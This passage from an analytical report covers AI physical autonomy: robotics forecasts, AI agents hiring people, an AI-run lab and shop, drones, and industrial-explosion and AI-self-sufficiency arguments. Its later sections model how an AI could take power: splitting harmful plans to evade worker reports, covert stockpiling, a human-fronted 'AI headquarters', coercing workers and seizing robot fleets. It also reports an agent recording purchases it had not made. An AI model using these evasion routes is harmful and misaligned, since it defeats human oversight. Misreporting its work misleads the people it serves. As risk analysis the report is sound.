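In 2016 the median respondent also gave a 90% chance that laundry folding would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. That forecast scores 0.81. The LEGO and race forecasts, both 50%, score 0.25 each, so the three physical tasks average 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% on all three. The Putnam forecast was at least as bad in the other direction, at only 10% by 2031. Three physical tasks are too few to show a general bias, and the race doesn't involve hands.

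The 2023 respondents had seen more of language models but still got the order wrong. They expected a robot to be able to wire a house in 17 years, AI to routinely prove publishable theorems in 22, and AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27. The survey required AI to do the last of these without further human input, so a strict judge might not count the Riemann proof. But AI has clearly come much closer to the mathematical tasks than robots have to wiring a house.

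Moravec described this pattern in 1988, so the respondents could have anticipated it. One likely reason they didn't is that many were giving rough guesses. In the 2022 results that Alexander lists, 16 of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly five years. These include laundry, LEGO, the Putnam contest and winning the World Series of Poker, although an AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five other milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

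Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible problem, and would choose about the same number whenever they were asked. That would explain why respondents put laundry about five years away in both 2016 and 2022. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order. A forecast of 2040 for house wiring therefore deserves little weight by itself, and the record gives no clear reason to move it earlier or later.

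### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a question can shift the answers more than they shifted between survey years. In 2016, the median respondent thought it more likely than not that AI could do 16 of the 32 tasks within ten years when asked for a probability by a given year, but 28 when asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% (Grace, 2017).

The largest effect concerns work as a whole. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ, but raise the possibility that people picture physical work when they think of occupations and forget it when they think of tasks. If so, the much-quoted 2047 date may not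 account for work that needs dexterity.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the two questions and found a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The respondents disagreed so much that no single date can represent expert opinion. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

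Changes in wording also limit comparisons between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a separate 2019 survey were more optimistic about LEGO than the 2016 group, but AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey's organizers had reworded many of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its own panel. In one question, the institute asked panellists to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, but its report presented the answers as the panellists' own probabilities. After a reader noticed the error, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

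### Few of the respondents build robots

The three surveys sampled authors from general AI and machine-learning venues, none of which specializes in robotics. People in industry were also only 61% as likely to respond to the 2023 survey as the average person contacted. Their low response rate matters more for forecasts about robots than for forecasts about mathematics, because companies hold much of the evidence about broken robot fingers and failed grasps.

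Roboticists might have given similar dates. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked an almost identical question about machines outperforming people at every task. The median date was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, compared with 2057 for the comparable figure in Grace's survey. Those dates concern all human work, though, and someone who has spent years repairing robot hands might agree with other researchers on a date around 2060 but disagree about whether robots will be able to do laundry next year.

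Experience with robots doesn't guarantee accuracy. Holson has built robots for a living, but he was far too pessimistic about his own household challenges. The surveys would be more informative if their organizers asked roboticists and machine-learning researchers the same questions about the same shirt, with a time limit and a required success rate.

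## How AI systems can act physically without dexterous robots

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect a robot to be able to wire a house until about 2040. An AI system with a bank account and a phone line could get a house wired much sooner by hiring an electrician. This would give the system only partial physical autonomy, because the electrician could refuse the job or report it, even though nobody would have to approve the system's plans. AI systems can also operate laboratory machines and steer vehicles, neither of which requires human-level dexterity. In 2026, all of these routes still depended on people, though to very different degrees.

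### Paying someone to shut the door

A driverless taxi can drive across a city, but it goes out of service if a passenger leaves a door open. Brooks reports that Waymo uses Honk, a towing and roadside-help app, to pay people about $20 to close the door. Fortune (2026) reports payments of up to $24 for closing a door and $80 for a tow, and notes that workers can spend up to an hour looking for the car. In Atlanta, Waymo has tested a system that alerts nearby DoorDash delivery drivers, according to Euronews (2026).

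Closing a car door takes almost no dexterity. A small motor could do it, and Waymo expects future cars to have one, though it has not given a date. Until then, paying people to close doors is cheap because doors are rarely left open. If one trip in 500 ended with an open door, a $24 fee would add about five cents to the average cost of a trip.

Depending on people is riskier when many machines need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars normally needs a person 1% of the time, ten people can cover the average demand, but a power cut that raises the share to 10% would require 100. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer. Stationary cars blocked junctions,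 and Waymo paused the service. It then changed its software so that the cars would make more decisions without human help.

### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has tested how much an AI system can do by hiring people. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and within a year had moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

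Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras. Human attendants greet the customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

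The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. People prepare and serve the food, following instructions that Mona sends on Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee explained that the model completely forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text it could take in.

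Part of the early spending went on setting up, but sales stayed low. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the computing for Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The shop had not made a profit by August either. AI systems can evidently open a business with premises and staff, but the café and the shop could not have kept going without Andon Labs' money.

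Luna's first dismissal of a worker suggests that people still help make decisions in the businesses, which Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes as having no human decision-makers. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether people would take a job that depended on an AI system alone.

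In June 2026 Petersson estimated that AI could already replace a vending-machine company completely, and that it was perhaps two years from replacing a business like Walmart and perhaps five from replacing health care businesses. His own shop still pays people to fill its shelves, so two years for Walmart looks far too short unless he meant only its managers.

Andon Labs has also tested whether AI systems can earn money with their own ideas. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google started 15 small businesses, which by early December 2026 had made 12 sales and lost a total of $2,742. New businesses often sell little at first, so the losses don't prove much, but there is no sign yet that a model can pay for a large workforce out of its own profits.

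### Services for hiring people

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website through which AI agents can hire people. It works roughly like this:

1. An agent connects to the service and searches for people by skill, place and hourly rate, or posts a task of its own.
2. It sets a price and the proof it wants, such as a photograph.
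3. People apply, and the agent or its owner picks one.
4. The service holds the payment until the agent or its owner accepts the proof.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026 but did not report how many jobs were completed. Independent counts of the listings suggest few were.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings collected on 20 February. The listings had room for 12,049 workers and had attracted 50,953 applications, but only about 295 places, or 2.4%, had been filled. (At one point the paper gives 295 as the number of listings filled, which can't be right, because 168 of the 303 were still open.) Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Ninety-nine listings arrived through the channels meant for software, but a person could have been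 behind any of them, so 99 is not a count of AI systems acting alone.

By 31 May there were more listings but still few from AI agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings, but requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 names. Three-quarters of the 72 were requests for something in the physical world, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork. Two rival services were almost empty, and had four listings between them when YeckehZaare checked again in August.

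Workers have had little luck earning money. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them followed an Instagram page as a small task and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes some live projects, including a laundromat with an AI manager and data collection for robotics companies. People may also have finished jobs without anyone updating the listings. Even so, RentAHuman clearly has too little paid work for the people willing to do it.

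The specialised services may not matter much, since Mona found its staff through ordinary job advertisements and Waymo uses apps that already had thousands of drivers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the worker's contract must still be with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform.

### A laboratory with a language model in charge

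Hired workers bring their own hands. Another approach is to arrange the work so that simple machines can do it. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's job was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it a mixture has produced. Each cycle had four steps:

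1. GPT-5 designed the contents of a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program checked that the ingredients were in stock and that the machines could dispense the amounts.
3. Other software turned the design into instructions. Robot arms carried the plate between machines that added the liquids, kept it warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
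4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed more plates.

Over six months, GPT-5 tried 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, and further tests brought the total to about 36,000. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in every mixture.

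The robot arms needed very little dexterity because every plate has the same standard shape. Ginkgo's staff did the work that varied, including preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading supplies. They also wrote all the programs that ran the machines, so GPT-5 could choose what went into a well but not invent a new procedure. When identical mixtures gave very different results in the first round, staff changed the solutions that were forming solids or were hard to dispense accurately.

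Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the staff also share the credit for the result. The largest improvement came after staff had switched to a different DNA template, improved the bacterial extract, and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. It is unclear from this how much each change contributed. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the small wells that the machines used, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre.

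The project is still good evidence that a language model can direct thousands of physical experiments without a dexterous robot. But the laboratory is flexible only within the procedures its staff have set up, and somebody has to keep it stocked.

### Drones and weapons

Flying takes less dexterity still, because a drone touches nothing on the way to its destination. A typical small drone has four rotors and climbs, tilts and turns by changing their speeds. Its software measures and corrects its motion many times a second. A gust that pushes the drone 20 cm off course rarely matters, whereas a robot putting a key into a lock will fail if the key is a few millimetres out of place.

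Navigation is mostly a matter of sensing. Satellite positioning is usually accurate to a few metres, but it can fail or an opponent can jam it. A drone can then estimate its position from its own measured acceleration, but if the sensor has a constant error *b*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

$$\Delta x=\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position estimate wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Cameras can correct this drift by recognizing landmarks. None of these problems involves dexterous manipulation.

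Choosing a target is harder, but the difficulty is in perception and judgement. Suppose a system classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, and one vehicle in 1,000 in an area is military. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would correctly flag about ten as military and wrongly flag about 100 civilian ones. A weapon like this could be physically able to strike long before anyone could trust it to choose targets.

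Drones give AI systems a lot of physical autonomy without hands, but only once they are in the air, because people still build, charge, repair and arm them.

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

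### Acting once, at scale and against resistance

How much an AI system could do in these ways depends on its goal. To act once, it may need only one willing person or one machine it can control. To act at scale, it also needs a steady source of money and some way to check the work and correct mistakes. If people try to stop it by freezing its accounts or cutting off its access, it has to keep its workers and machines despite that.

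Persuasion, money and software may well be enough to give an AI system great physical influence. Generals and company directors have such influence, and they seldom do the physical work themselves. Labour for simple tasks is also cheap. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample offered $25 per worker, so 10,000 such tasks would cost $250,000. A system that got money from a wealthy backer, or stole it, would not first need to run a profitable business such as a café.

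Workers may also not know whom they are working for. In February, RentAHuman labelled the requester as "human" on 300 of 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software channels. Some people were already using the site for dubious tasks, such as opening fake accounts, impersonating someone or gathering information about a place. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, and found that the site had no such screening. An AI system doesn't need to recruit anyone to operate a networked machine if it has access to the controls.

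The case on the other side is that people refuse, notice, report and are slow. If each of *n* workers has an independent chance *r* of becoming suspicious and reporting a harmful plan, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P=1-(1-r)^n$$

With *r* at 1%, the chance of at least one report is about 10% for ten workers, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. An AI system could divide the plan into pieces that each look innocent, but that takes more workers. If one person doing the whole job had a 5% chance of reporting it, and ten people each doing a tenth of it had a 0.5% chance, the overall risk with ten people would still be 4.9%. Splitting the job helps only if each worker's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of workers rises. It may well, since someone paid $25 to photograph a building has little reason to suspect anything. But the AI system then has to coordinate the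 pieces, and current systems are not good at keeping track of many jobs. When about 25 *Fortune* staff tested an Andon Labs purchasing agent, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Lichtenberg reports that it then ordered everything the night before the event.

The agent also refused requests for firearms and a forged letter of authorization. Refusals by AI models could prevent some harm before a request reaches any worker, but they don't protect against a system that is itself pursuing a harmful goal.

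The argument that an AI system needs no robot hands is strongest for a single act, because the worker may finish before anyone understands what the act was for, and a report would then come too late. The argument is also strong for large but harmless projects, such as running a café, because nobody has a reason to report them. In 2026, the obstacle to such projects was that AI managers ran the businesses badly, which better models could fix without any progress in robotics.

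The argument is weakest for projects that people would resist. A large harmful project would need many workers for a long time, and some would probably find out what they were part of. Banks could then block its payments, and owners could shut down the laboratories and vehicle fleets it used. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over and park. An AI system that had taken over the controls could block such an order for a while, but would still need people to charge and repair the cars.

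Some human helpers might stay. Political movements and criminal groups keep followers who know that the authorities are against them, and a persuasive AI system might do the same. What an AI system can achieve through persuasion and money therefore depends largely on how many people its plan needs, for how long, and whether they would still help if they understood it. Dexterous robots would matter most for plans that people would abandon, because an AI system that controlled enough robots would not need human labour.

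## Robots replacing human labour and the industrial explosion argument

An AI system would need enough capable robots to do without human labour, and people would have to build the first ones. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that once robots can build more robots, their numbers could double every year, and eventually every few weeks or days. Dexterity matters because a factory that still needs people for a few awkward jobs can grow only as fast as it can find people to do them.

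### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to happen in three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers. Better instructions and management could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, including those in robot factories. The whole system could then copy itself about once a year.
3. The machines become smaller and faster, ending with nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. These machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

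The first stage of an industrial explosion doesn't require dexterous robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario AI 2027, described this stage in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI system would watch an unskilled worker through a phone and explain where each part goes, using the person as a kind of "moist robot".

The one-year estimate for the second stage assumes today's physical technology and AI that can do all the thinking. The faster estimates rest partly on comparisons with living things. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in a few hours. These rates show that physics allows such fast growth. But a robot economy has to make motors, bearings and computer chips as well as more robots, while grass only has to reproduce itself, so the comparison is little evidence of when anyone could build machines that multiply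 that fast.

The other support is the experience curve, which relates the cost of making something to the number made so far:

$$C(n)=C_1\,n^{-b}$$

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *n* is the total number made. Every doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of 0.32 means costs fall by 20% each time.

Suppose that 100,000 robots initially double in number once a year, and each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. After about 18 doublings, in just under five years, there would be about 21 billion robots, doubling weekly. If each doubling took only 10% less time, weekly doubling would require about 19 quadrillion robots, or more than two million per person. The argument for weekly doubling therefore depends heavily on a learning rate that nobody has measured for robots that build robots, or on a new technology that skips much of the learning curve. Davidson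 and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses natural resources as a limit on growth.

### Doubling an economy in a year

The best evidence for the one-year figure comes from records of what industries buy from one another. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables covering 402 industries in 2017. He assumed that AI could do all human work, and asked how fast the industries could grow if they put everything they made into expanding. John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate this maximum. In simplified form it is

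$$\alpha=\max_x\;\min_i\;\frac{(Bx)_i}{(Ax)_i}$$

where *x* is the mix of industries, (*Ax*)ᵢ is the amount of product *i* that they need at the start of a year, and (*Bx*)ᵢ is the amount they have at the end. The slowest-growing product sets the pace. If a given mix triples its steel and doubles its machine tools but makes only 1.5 times as many chips, the whole economy can grow only 1.5-fold until it shifts resources towards chips. The best possible mix gives α, and an α of 2 means doubling in a year.

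Binder found that an automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he included construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and new factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double, because few robots or machine tools would exist yet, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production could still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

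The tables are much better evidence than a comparison with algae, but they describe broad industries. A shortage of one kind of lithography machine, which prints the patterns on chips, could stall every chip factory without appearing in a total for all semiconductor machinery. The calculation also assumes capable robots. Binder argues that hardware is not what limits them, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. These examples support his view that intelligence can make up for a crude hand, but they don't show that a robot hand can work for years without repair.

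He also calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. A robot working at a fifth of human speed, roughly how fast Figure's robot folds towels, would take 30 weeks. Adding a $100,000 pair of hands would extend that to about two and a half years, and the hands might not last that long. However, Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the growth of a fully automated economy, because they make up a small part of its output. Expensive, fragile hands may therefore delay the start of an industrial explosion more than they slow it later.

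### A million robots a month

AI 2027, published in 2025, describes one scenario for the build-up. AI systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent that December. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI directs human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year if it were isolated, and it grows faster because it trades with the human economy. In mid-2030, after robots have taken over nearly all the work, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

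The scenario's pace is based on how quickly American car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that superintelligent managers could make such a switch about five times faster. He told 80,000 Hours that Elon Musk seems to build factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is weak evidence for a factor of five. Better management can remove waiting and mistakes, but Musk's speed is little guide to how long it takes to make a precision grinding machine.

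Notes to AI 2027 compare the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If it weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons and makes its own weight in cars in under five months. But the comparison leaves out the plants that supply the factory with steel, chips and many other parts. If those plants weighed four times as much as the car factory, they and the factory together would take about two years to produce their combined weight in cars.

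In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimated how quickly ordinary human managers could increase robot production. They assumed that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. The AI 2027 scenario reaches a rate of 12 million robots a year two years earlier.

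But the two figures may not count the same machines. In the scenario's alternative ending, the robot totals include all the new kinds of robot, many of which can't move around. Manufacturers already made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, so the number alone isn't implausible.

Factories are one constraint on humanoid production. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when cost is not a concern, and usually two years or more in the West, although an American car plant can switch products in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

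Another constraint is the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that world production could currently support about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming simple hands. If manufacturers widely adopted hands as complex as Tesla's, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. The most dexterous robots would therefore be the hardest to mass-produce. Suppliers can expand, and many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such complex hands. But a robot army that had to maintain its own machines would need at least some robots that have them.

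Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, answered "sort of no" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for a programming milestone roughly similar to the scenario's from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still more than a year later than in the scenario. If the later events kept the same spacing, robot production would reach a million a month around early 2030 and AI systems would take over in the autumn of 2031. The update is about software, so it gives no new evidence that the spacing is right.

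*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower path, on which superintelligence arrives about 18 months after superhuman programmers instead of nine. In one branch, China pulls ahead largely by making more robots, and wins a war fought with drones and robots. If robot production decides such a race, each side has a strong reason not to slow down.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

If the number of robots doubles every *T* years, then growing from *N*₀ to *N* takes

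$$t=T\log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Going from 100,000 to one billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. The table shows how long this would take, along with two other cases.

| Doubling time | 100,000 to 10 million | 100,000 to 1 billion | 1,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
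| 1 month | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The early doublings take as long as the late ones but are much easier to overlook. If the number of robots doubled every year, a world with 100,000 robots would add another 100,000 in the first year. In the last year, as the total reached about one billion, it would add about 500 million, more than five times annual car production.

A starting figure of 100,000 is about right for humanoid bodies. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports market researcher Counterpoint's estimate that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Denain and Rivière estimate about 16,000 for 2025. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, the two-year total will be about 70,000.

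Other counts differ by a factor of two, which changes the answer by only one doubling. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two research firms' estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide, and an industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put the country's total above 40,000.

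The definition of a capable robot matters far more. None of these robots has general dexterity, so if capable means generally dexterous, the starting number is zero. Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. According to the industry report that Tao and Zhang describe, the sector is moving into "routine deployment", but China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) describes robots working on trial factory lines. Nobody seems to publish a count of humanoids that do paid manual work at close to human speed. If there were 1,000, reaching a billion would take 6.6 more doublings than it would from 100,000.

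The number of capable robots could also jump. A manufacturer can install a better control policy overnight, which could make a year's output of nearly useless robots capable of useful work. This only works if their hands and sensors are already good enough, because a software update can't add fingers or make them last longer.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four times those of a year earlier, so they doubled about every six months. Denain and Rivière found the same pace for 2022 to 2025, but they consider it unreliable because production started from almost nothing. Industrial robot arms, a mature product with proven uses, take about eight years to double. Today's growth also depends on people building the robots, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots could build one another.

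### The argument that AI needs people

The Berkeley-based evaluator METR employs Ajeya Cotra, who has written most directly about when AI could survive without people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the milestone as a set of AI systems, with their machines and supply chains, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. From this one can build an argument that dangerous AI would have to wait:

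1. AI systems run on chips, power and buildings that wear out.
2. Repairing and replacing these takes skilled hands along the whole supply chain.
3. Until there are enough capable robots, only people can supply those hands.
4. So an AI system that killed people or lost their cooperation before then would eventually stop working.

Cotra accepts the argument as it applies to human extinction. She writes that if AI systems killed everyone too early, "they would be taking themselves down with us". Alexander likewise explains that the 2030 date in AI 2027 is when AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without humans.

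Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mostly about robots' reliability and how many odd jobs people would still have to do.

Those odd jobs matter much more for self-sufficiency than for growth. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to the last one. That is reasonable for an economy with people in it, but without them production would stop as soon as it needed the task only they could do. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before AI could survive on its own.

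### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is sound, but hardware doesn't fail all at once. If 10% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. The trouble is that a data centre needs everything else too. If *S*ᵢ is the stock of an essential item and *u*ᵢ is the amount used each year, the centre can run for

$$t=\min_i\frac{S_i}{u_i}$$

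years. With enough chips for six years and enough pumps for two, but coolant filters for only four months, it has four months. An AI system that planned ahead could stockpile the scarce items, and a company holding a few years of spare parts wouldn't look suspicious. It could also make its software more efficient and run on fewer machines. Stocks could probably cover a gap of months or a few years, provided that robots could already handle emergencies such as a fire or a failed power line.

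The second premise is weaker in a world that AI has redesigned. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt machines with bigger knobs. Binder adds that an engineer can mount a drill directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it. But someone has to do the rebuilding, and the old plants must keep running meanwhile. Lee says some tasks would be hard to redesign, such as crawling under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. The jobs are also scattered, so a person who can fix the last 1% of problems at a mine in Chile can't help at a chip plant in Taiwan.

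Chip plants are probably where human labour is hardest to replace. Lee thinks restarting them could take decades if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He suspects that most routine work in the plants is already automated and that people are needed mainly when a machine breaks. If so, the remaining jobs require both rare knowledge and the kind of repair work that is hardest for robots.

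Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, and that future systems may learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. The first stage of the industrial explosion could provide training data, since an AI system that directs technicians through cameras and earpieces would record what they do. But video doesn't capture touch, so AI might learn what the technicians know before it learns their manual skills.

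The third premise is roughly true in 2026, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because AI could get skilled manual work done by paying or threatening people. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need bodies at first. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and have them rent servers and property as an "AI headquarters". They would need robots and weapons factories only after that. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not recognize the threat.

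Such a headquarters would still need chips and parts from outside, and its suppliers could cut it off. How much this protects people depends on how many workers the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks AI with millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human workers, so a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. Lee thinks it would need many more, perhaps tens of millions.

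Suppose AI now depends on 30 million workers. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed could put in about four times a worker's weekly hours. Allowing for charging and repairs, 10 million robots might be enough, which is only 6.6 doublings from 100,000. If the robots worked at a fifth of human speed, the number would be closer to 50 million. Either way, AI could become self-sufficient long before there were a billion robots, though they would need to have the right skills and be in the right places.

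The conclusion also assumes that AI wants to survive and judges its situation correctly. A system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal that doesn't require its own survival, or by overestimating its robots. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly control the world while still relying on human labour. The dependence argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a careful AI wouldn't kill everyone early, but a poor reason to expect that AI couldn't take power early.

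### AI that speeds up robotics

Robots might also become dexterous sooner because AI helps improve them. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research first, reach superintelligence, and only then focus on robots. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses three milestones for each field of work. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress without people, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt the field more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data, so the main remaining tasks would be building and deploying enough robots.

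There is already some evidence for part of this. Google DeepMind's general-purpose model has built simulations for robots and found causes of failed attempts, and language models became much better at controlling robots during the autumn of 2026. Research that still needs physical tests can speed up only so much, however. If thinking and programming take up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI does that part *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

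$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

If a ten-year project to develop a reliable robot hand consists of seven years of thinking and programming and three years of building and testing, making the thinking and programming 50 times faster would shorten the project to about 3.1 years. Speeding up that part further could not bring the total below three years.

AI could also shorten the tests. A thousand robots practising for a week get about 19 years of experience between them, and better simulations could reduce the practice they need. AI 2027 predicts both in its notes, and assumes that companies such as Tesla will have large fleets of robots by 2027. Tesla still had no fleet collecting data in late 2026. Adding robots also helps less with long wear tests. AI will probably speed up progress on control policies much more than progress on durability, so the time to self-sufficiency may come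 to depend on hardware even if software is the main problem today.

### If dexterity comes early, in the middle or late

What matters most for loss of control is when capable robots become common compared with when AI becomes able to outmanoeuvre people.

| Dexterity arrives | Loss-of-control scenario | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Early: millions of capable robots exist before AI can outmanoeuvre people | AI could take over robots that people had already built and would have little reason to wait | Before AI reaches that level; perhaps very little afterwards |
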